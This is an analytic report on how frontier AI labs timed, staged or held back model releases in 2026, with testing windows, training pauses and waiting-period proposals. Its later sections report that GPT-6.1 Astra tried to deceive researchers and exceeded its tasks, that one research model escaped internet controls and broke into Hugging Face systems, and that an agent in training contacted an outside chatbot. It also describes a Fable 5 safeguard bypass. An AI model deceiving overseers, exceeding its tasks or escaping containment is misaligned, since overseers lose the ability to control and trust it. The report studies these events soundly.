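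### Whether labs keep finished models in reserve

Taboga describes speculation that US labs keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga finds the order of events in July 2026 consistent with this strategy but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

Altman's memo gives some support to the idea of a reserve, meaning a finished model that the developer holds until it has a reason to launch. The memo shows that, within two weeks of Gemini 3's launch, OpenAI had an unreleased model that it considered better. But GPT-5.2 does not fit the description well if some of OpenAI's employees still wanted more time to improve it. Simo's statement that "we don't turn around these models in just a week" rules out building a model in reply to Google, but leaves open whether OpenAI had been holding a finished one.

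The testing dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic held finished models in reserve. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended around November 20, four days before the launch. If Opus 4.6 had been finished and waiting, Anthropic could have given UK AISI weeks with it instead of three days without delaying the launch. A developer might keep a finished model secret even from testers until it decides to launch, which would also lead to short testing periods. But Anthropic had limited time to hold Opus 5 back. The model's training data run to May 2026, which left at most twelve weeks to complete training, test the model and prepare the launch.

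A developer that releases models often can seem to keep finished ones in reserve to answer rivals, even if it never holds one back. Suppose the last stage of testing and preparation takes three weeks. In 2024, when Anthropic released a model every 116 days, it would have had one in that stage 18% of the time (21 ÷ 116). In early 2026, when the gap was 29 days, it would have had one in that stage 72% of the time (21 ÷ 29). So when a rival launched a model in 2026, Anthropic would usually have had one nearly ready, and could have released it within days, either slightly early or on schedule.

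Developers did hold back finished models in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos among them, but they gave safety as the reason.

### How much chance explains

Five leading models in 13 days is unusual but could happen if release dates were random. The seven labs in Segreto's data together released a flagship every 14 days on average in 2025. At that rate, any given release has about a 1% chance of being followed by four more within 12 days. Each of the year's 26 or so releases could start such a run, so the chance of at least one run in a year is at most about 30%. Without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released a week after GPT-5.1, the run would be fairly ordinary.

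The gap between K3 and Opus 5 is even weaker evidence. At the pace of early 2026, about half of Anthropic's launches would come within eight days after a rival's flagship release by chance alone. A similar gap separates Anthropic's Opus 4.7 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released one week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

The February launches are harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI released a model about every 25 working days in early 2026, and Anthropic released six in half a year. If the dates were random, the chance that at least one of the six would fall on the same day as an OpenAI release is about 22% (1 − (24/25)^6). Launches within minutes of each other are much less likely, unless both companies usually make announcements at the same time of day. One company probably chose its launch hour to match the other's, though moving a launch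 by hours affects testing less than moving it by days or weeks.

### Whether a leading developer moved first

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 six days before Google released Gemini 3, making it the first release in this period that may have been timed to preempt a rival. But there is no report that OpenAI brought the date forward, and GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, well above OpenAI's average gap between releases that year. Google took even longer, almost eight months, to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro as its flagship.

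Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 while many programmers still considered it the best model, a few minutes before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The order fits preemption, but such a short lead has almost no commercial value beyond the day's headlines. The release would count as preemption only if Anthropic brought it forward because it expected OpenAI's launch, and the nearly constant gaps between Opus releases suggest that it did not.

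Opus 5 is the clearest case of a leader taking sales from its own model. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already top of Artificial Analysis's index, and 45 days after launching it, Anthropic released Opus 5, a model close to it at half the price. If a customer who pays 10 for Fable 5 would pay 5 for the same work on Opus 5, Anthropic gains from the switch only if it would otherwise have had a more than even chance of losing that customer, ignoring the cost of running the models. Cheaper rivals make losing customers more likely, but K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already on sale, so Anthropic was not acting before its rivals.

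The evidence of a changed release date is strongest for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's response to a model that Google had already launched. The one-week lag on OpenRouter shows the same order, with Anthropic's releases following rivals'. The best-documented case of a developer launching early because it feared a rival would come first is still ChatGPT in 2022, when OpenAI had no popular chatbot of its own to replace.

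## Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6: strong models held back or released in stages in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. Willison wrote that day that, in Anthropic's view, the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. A developer that mainly wanted to preempt its rivals would have started selling its best model at once. In June, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's next two models and then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

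### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

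By June 2, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It wanted to offer similar abilities to everyone, but wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

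Meanwhile, Anthropic's customers moved to Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, both weaker than the model the company was holding back.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, a week after writing that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Fable models have Mythos-level abilities, with safeguards that block or limit their use in risky areas. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 the same day for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic says it had spent the preceding weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards, so it may have meant on June 2 that they were not ready yet.

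Anthropic's own teams and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None of the outside testers, who included the US government and UK AISI, found a universal jailbreak. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for nine weeks by then, but that did not give METR enough time with Mythos 5, the next version.

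On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

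The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new model. This account comes only from Anthropic, which had predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

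After the government lifted its controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It also returned Fable 5 to general sale. Customers could use Opus 4.8 during the suspension. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.8 when it launched Fable 5, the order would have left them without either model.

METR had a more clearly defined access window for the next version, Mythos 5.1. It could use the model for 10 business days before the September release (METR, 2026), half the time described as appropriate for most serious risks in the EU code. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member.

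### Two weeks with trusted partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the order against Fable 5. According to AINews (2026), only a small group of partners could use it at first, through Codex and the API. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before the announcement. The government then asked it to start with trusted partners and to tell officials which organizations were taking part.

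The Department of Commerce approved a public launch of GPT-5.6 after CAISI ran more safety tests, according to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Natural 20's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. On 10,000 chips, that would take about three days, so this kind of testing need not delay a launch much. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* describes the safeguards as a combination of refusals by the model, programs that could pause a response for review, and monitoring of accounts for repeated misuse.

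OpenAI objected to making such government control permanent, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending against cyberattacks. But it also argued that starting with a preview would broaden access faster than an immediate release. Fable 5's suspension made that argument plausible. By the OpenRouter estimates, a developer that stopped advancing for 13 days while its rivals continued could lose about 7% of its share (2.07 × 13/365 = 0.07 log points). A suspension of unknown length could reduce its share much more.

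Release dates in these weeks show little about competition. In *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, Platformer wrote that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had needed the government's approval to launch, so the shared date is weak evidence that either company was reacting to the other.

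### Staff use comes first

Delaying a public release does not delay the developer's own use of the model. The table shows who could use two of these models and when.

| Model | Developer's staff | Selected organizations | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February (early version) | April 7 | Not released; Fable 5 followed on June 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-May, by one report | June 26 | July 9 |

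Anthropic's staff therefore had a Mythos model for about fifteen weeks before the public could use Fable 5. They could switch their work from the older model to the new one as soon as they preferred it, with no effect on sales.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing an AI model before its release is not enough, because the model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. Such testing makes most sense for products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a model that writes code for its developer could damage the company's systems before any outside tester sees it. If testing begins only when a public launch is near, even a long evaluation comes too late for those risks.

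METR has since tested models that developers use internally. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### The gap between internal and public models

In November 2026, METR compared Anthropic's internal and public models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its chart shows their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's own. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

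Jacob Brinton's post *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses the chart to calculate the gap between the best internal and best public model for each day from late February to late September. It reports an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the time Fable 5 was unavailable.

Some internal models had smaller leads. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points for two of them, which it estimated was about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, Brinton's 5 points would be about nine weeks (5/29 × 52).

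Testing models before release makes some gap unavoidable. Three weeks of final testing would account for about 1.7 points, a third of Brinton's average. The rest could come from a decision to hold a model back, slow work on safeguards or government restrictions, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributes. The gap in points also depends on how fast models improve. If progress doubled to 58 points a year, the same nine-week delay would leave the public about 10 points behind.

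### Why keep the best model inside?

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview for safety reasons. Competition can lead a firm to launch a product it would otherwise hold back for such reasons, even though the product is just as dangerous. In the earlier example, launching a better product was worth 4 a year to a firm without rivals, and 11 to a firm that could keep out a rival otherwise certain to launch. If the firm expected harm from the product to cost it 6 a year, it would wait in the first case and launch in the second.

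A developer could also cite safety as a pretext for protecting sales of its current model. This explanation does not fit Anthropic well, because the company replaced its best public model twice while it was limiting Mythos Preview.

Scarce computing power is another possible reason to hold back a strong model. If a developer's chips are fully in use and its new model needs three times as many chips per request, each chip moved to the new model brings in less money unless customers pay at least three times as much for it. The developer would then do better to keep selling the old model and use the new one only where it is most valuable, perhaps in its own research. If serving became cheaper or the developer got more chips, it would again have an incentive to replace the old model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price, but Anthropic attributed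 the limited release to missing safeguards, not to a shortage of chips.

A developer can use a model in its own research while selling it to customers, so it gains from withholding the model only if a release would slow that research or help competitors. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, lists the work a release requires: building safeguards and user interfaces, arranging secure access through cloud companies, and training the model for tasks that do little for AI research, such as making slides. If being first to build the next model is worth far more than a few months of sales, the developer may skip this work. Its old model would then stay on sale longer, even though its staff moved to new models as quickly as before.

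A developer may also use its best model to make products instead of selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this could suit a lab with a narrow lead, because rivals would have to build competing products with older models. The new model would then take more sales from other software companies, including the lab's own API customers, than from the lab's older models. The article adds that this would probably destroy the lab's API revenue. Altman has rejected the idea, saying of AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

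A developer that fears imitation expects to gain less from a launch, because competitors can study a public model or train their own models on its answers. In the earlier example, launching seven weeks before a rival earned an extra 0.5. If imitation let the rival catch up in four weeks, the gain would fall to 0.3 (4 × 4/52), but the developer would still lose just as many sales of its old model.

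Anthropic worries about helping competitors. It removed from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". But fear of imitation is probably not the main reason it limited Mythos Preview, since Google, a direct competitor, was one of the first partners to get the model.

### "The Oracle's Gambit"

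*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) examines how long defenders should have a new model before attackers get it, if the model can help both. It describes a game in which a lab announces its release plan, then a defender and an attacker respond. The defender represents everyone who fixes software and gets the model immediately, while the attacker gets it after a delay of *W* weeks. The lab can also release the model to both at once (*W* = 0) or withhold it from both, which the paper calls an embargo.

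To protect users from a flaw, the defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backward from the patch once it ships. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. For example, the researchers estimate that writing an exploit succeeds 14% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 26% of the time with Mythos Preview.

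A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Opus 4.6, the attacker has a 0.22 probability each week of finding a flaw, then a 0.14 probability each week of turning it into a working exploit, so the two steps take 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks, on average. The table applies this calculation to both sides, for a single flaw and without the option of working backward from a patch.

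| Who has which model | Average time to ship a patch | Average time to write an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds both up but doubles the attacker's lead, from 1.5 weeks to about 3. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks ahead. The defender needs an early start even when it ships the patch first, because users take about nine more weeks to install it and the attacker can keep exploiting the flaw on unpatched computers.

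The lab chooses the delay that maximizes

*U* = *u* − *cW*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare, which falls with damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's work, and *c* is the lab's cost for each week of delay. One unit is the damage from exploiting a flaw for a week when no one has installed a patch. The researchers set *c* at 0.05.

With two flaws to fix, the best delay for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this delay raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The lab loses 1.2 (0.05 for each week of delay), which leaves a net gain of about 2.3. With only one flaw, the best delay is typically 12 weeks. Across 150 random sets of success rates, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 95% of cases.

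The case for a head start is stronger than the case for any particular number of days. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results and system cards. The researchers had no data on how much a lab loses by delaying a release, and larger losses would shorten the best delay. Their model also leaves out competition between labs. By the OpenRouter estimates, a developer could lose about 60% of its share if it released nothing for 24 weeks while its rivals continued. Anthropic reduced this risk by updating its Opus models while it limited the release of Mythos.

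Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, much sooner than the 24 weeks in the researchers' model. But Fable 5 came with safeguards, which that model does not include, so the public did not get everything the partners had. As long as those safeguards hold, vetted defenders keep an advantage even after the public release.

Other developers can shorten a head start without meaning to. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos Preview essentially tied with GPT-5.5 on all comparable tests of cyber ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a lab waits 24 weeks to release a model, attackers may therefore already have a similar one without any safeguards.

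Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. But Anthropic wrote in June that the slowest part of the work was now confirming, reporting and patching the flaws that Mythos found. More time helps only if software makers have enough people to do that work and users install the patches.

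### The case against holding back

Early access helps only the defenders who get it, which the game leaves out by treating all defenders as one player. Project Glasswing included about 200 organizations after its June expansion, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Defenders outside the project had to use weaker models. By choosing the partners, a developer also decides whose software gets protected first.

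Holding a model back also means that fewer people can discover its problems. Once a model is released, millions of users try things that a few testers would not think of, and independent researchers can check the developer's claims. METR's work on internal models partly makes up for this, but most of the main evidence behind its November assessment was not public.

The developer also gains a private research advantage. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that Anthropic's best internal models speed up its engineering more than OpenAI's do. If a lab uses such an internal model to build the next one, its lead can grow while competitors and the public see only the older version. Brinton argues that this intensifies the race between labs because each has to guess how far ahead the others are.

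Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor, because before using the model this way, a lab has to solve every problem it would have to solve before a public release. This is convincing for a model that might deceive its users or act against their instructions, since it could do the same to the developer's staff. It is less convincing for misuse, because a model can behave well with its developer's employees and still help a determined outsider write an exploit. A lab might reasonably trust such a model with research before it has safeguards good enough for a public release.

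Patel and Brinton would both restrict labs to publicly released models for this kind of research, and Patel would also require 90 days of public use first. Such a rule would give a developer a new reason to replace its public model quickly. An extra week of safety review now delays sales but not research; under the rule it would delay both, so the developer would be under more pressure to shorten the review.

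## Shelved models, pauses and required waiting times, August to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it announced that it was holding GPT-6.1 back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior.

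In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in working without human help. A model that keeps trying until it finishes a task is more useful but also more likely to try something it has no permission to do.

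OpenAI had scheduled GPT-6.1 for October but launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so its customers waited at most two months longer for a new flagship. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, so a developer mainly trying to stay ahead of its rivals would have had good reason to release GPT-6.1 anyway.

The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than usual, because the company was short of computing power. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI also had a reason to look careful, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But if OpenAI had only wanted to save computing power, it could have given a less embarrassing reason than its own model's misconduct.

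### Pauses in training

During a pause in training, a developer can't improve a model but may still sell one, which a delay in release would prevent. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and released new models during or soon after both pauses.

The first pause followed a security incident in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On August 7 OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

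OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it improved their isolation and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

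The second pause began on September 20. An AI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, they were expected to pause such activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and it has since built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

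| Step | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Product releases, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
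| Anthropic's delayed run | One pretraining run | Research and development | Six weeks |

Neither pause by itself gave outside testers more time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause, and Apollo had only three days with the model. The September pause stopped both training and evaluations. If it covered GPT-6.1, it cut up to 11 days of testing just before the model's planned launch, which may have contributed to the delay.

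A pause may also delay research by much less time than the pause lasts. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although the true figure is probably slightly higher. Researchers can keep finding improvements during the delay and use them when the run starts.

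The new safeguards also require extra computing power for as long as they are in use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If monitored activity accounts for half of a training run's computing, the run needs 10% more computing in total, so a ten-week run would take eleven weeks on the same chips.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

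On September 28, the day it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). It proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal it has not yet reached.

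In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviews between the stages of a model's life and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model starts in an isolated research environment and must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people and software can monitor it before OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI considers this a large change in risk.

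Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts that monitoring produced while staff used the model. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. A longer period of staff use therefore gives the final review more evidence, but also exposes the company to the model for longer.

These reviews depend on evidence and have no fixed length. This makes sense when one model needs three weeks of testing and another needs three months, but the company that decides whether the evidence is sufficient also loses sales while it waits. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

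### What the safety frameworks allow when rivals go ahead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

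The reasoning is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse but much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because one company's uncontrolled model does not make a second one safer.

The clause could also weaken safeguards across the industry. If every developer adopted it, the least careful one would in effect set the standard, since the others would only need somewhat stronger safeguards. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

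Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping them is that a careful developer that pauses alone loses its influence while others continue.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested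 in the practice.

Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The strategy therefore gives Anthropic a safety argument, as well as a commercial one, for releasing strong models quickly, so it is hard to tell from a fast release which mattered more.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland expects that to take many years of slower development.

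### The price of waiting alone

According to the OpenRouter estimates, a leading developer that releases nothing while its rivals keep releasing models loses share at 2.07 log points a year. Over six weeks, the loss is 2.07 × 6/52 = 0.24 log points, or about 21% of the developer's share. A market share of 27% would fall to about 21%.

This is an upper figure because it assumes that customers leave as soon as a rival's model becomes more attractive. In practice, half of the shift to a new model takes about five and a half weeks. If customers move at a steady proportional rate *k*, which is then ln 2 ÷ 5.5 = 0.126 a week, the loss after *T* weeks in log points is

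(2.07 ÷ 52) × [*T* − (1 − e^(−*kT*)) ÷ *k*].

For six weeks, this gives 0.07 log points, or about 7%. More customers would leave in the following weeks unless the delayed model came out and gave them a reason to stay.

| Delay in release | Waiting alone, customers switch at once | Waiting alone, customers switch gradually | All closed developers wait, customers switch at once | All closed developers wait, customers switch gradually |
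|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 weeks | 21% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 weeks | 38% | 21% | 12% | 6% |

When all the developers of closed models wait, only open-weight models give customers a growing reason to leave. Each developer then loses share at 0.53 log points a year, about a quarter of the rate if it waited alone. If open-weight models keep catching up, the rate rises to 1.09, and each developer would lose up to 12% of its share in a six-week delay.

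If customers switch developers gradually, a developer that tests one release for two extra weeks would lose about 1% of its share by the end of the delay, even if no rival waited. But a developer that adds two weeks to every release stays two weeks further behind, so it keeps losing customers until its share settles up to 8% below what it would otherwise have been.

OpenAI makes the same argument for joint delays. It described its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the limit would be or how a developer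 would pass the check.

AI developers have been slow to agree on a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, which Siddiqui thinks could be difficult.

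A developer could gain market share by breaking such an agreement. Suppose three developers, each with 27% of the market, agree to wait six weeks, but one secretly keeps improving its model. At the usual rate of progress, it would gain a lead of about 0.12 units of capability, and by the formula behind the 2.07 rate, its share would eventually rise to about 34%. Each developer would therefore want proof that the others were waiting. A private agreement to delay products could also conflict with competition law, which is one reason to have a government set the waiting period.

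### Proposals for a waiting period

In his first essay on pacing, from earlier in the fall of 2026, Amodei asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. He also called on democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and on the United States to try to coordinate with China, but he did not set a minimum time.

His second essay, published on November 30, proposes that developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve their future models. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. The restriction would apply only to research, so a developer could sell the model during the wait, and the share losses in the table would not apply.

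The rule would still reduce the pressure to cut testing short when a developer wants to use a new model for research. Each day of testing now delays that use by a day. Under the rule, the developer would have to wait 60 days anyway, so it could test for the full 60 days without further delay. But it would still lose sales for each extra day before a public release, so the rule would do less to protect the evaluation before a launch.

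Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one AI model after another. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly weaker.

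Using the same model, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the point at which AI could fully automate AI research by about two months, and the point at which it could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The similar results do not confirm each other, since they come from the same model, and Lifland calls his estimates highly uncertain. Both sets of results fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his first essay, hoped pacing might provide.

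annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would cover all internal use, not just AI research. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The period might have to grow because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many agents working together, take longer to appear.

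Developers could continue training during the wait. If the wait blocked further training, annawang argues, they would submit fewer versions for testing. A developer that filed a new version every week under a 10-day rule would always have one between 10 and 17 days old, so its staff could keep working.

Patel offers the rule requiring 90 days of public use as an amendment to Amodei's proposal. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to catch up while American companies waited.

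Another approach is to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as similar to or slightly better than a waiting period, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Laws and codes

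The European Union's code of practice comes closest to setting a minimum time for evaluating a model, with a guideline of 20 business days. But companies sign the code voluntarily, and its wording allows for exceptions. miclchen also quotes AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that calls the same period "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires reports but sets no minimum testing period. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer could comply after three days of testing or sixty, provided it followed its own framework and described its work honestly.

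New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It does not set a minimum testing time either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The federal government has so far vetted models case by case. Its request for a limited first release of GPT-5.6, which lasted 13 days, applied only to that model. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged the industry to take steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Because embedded evaluators are always present, they do not need a separate testing window, but they can delay a release only if someone has the power to act on their findings.

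| Rule or proposal | Minimum time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | None strictly; 20 business days as a guide | Adequate evaluation by companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | None | Published framework and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Federal vetting of GPT-5.6 | None in general; 13 days in this case | Government tests and a limited first release |
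| Amodei's first essay | None | Embedded evaluators and coordination |
| Amodei's second essay | 60–90 days before use in AI research | Testing, audits and power to block models |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days before internal use, perhaps rising to 90 | A hash filed with an auditor |
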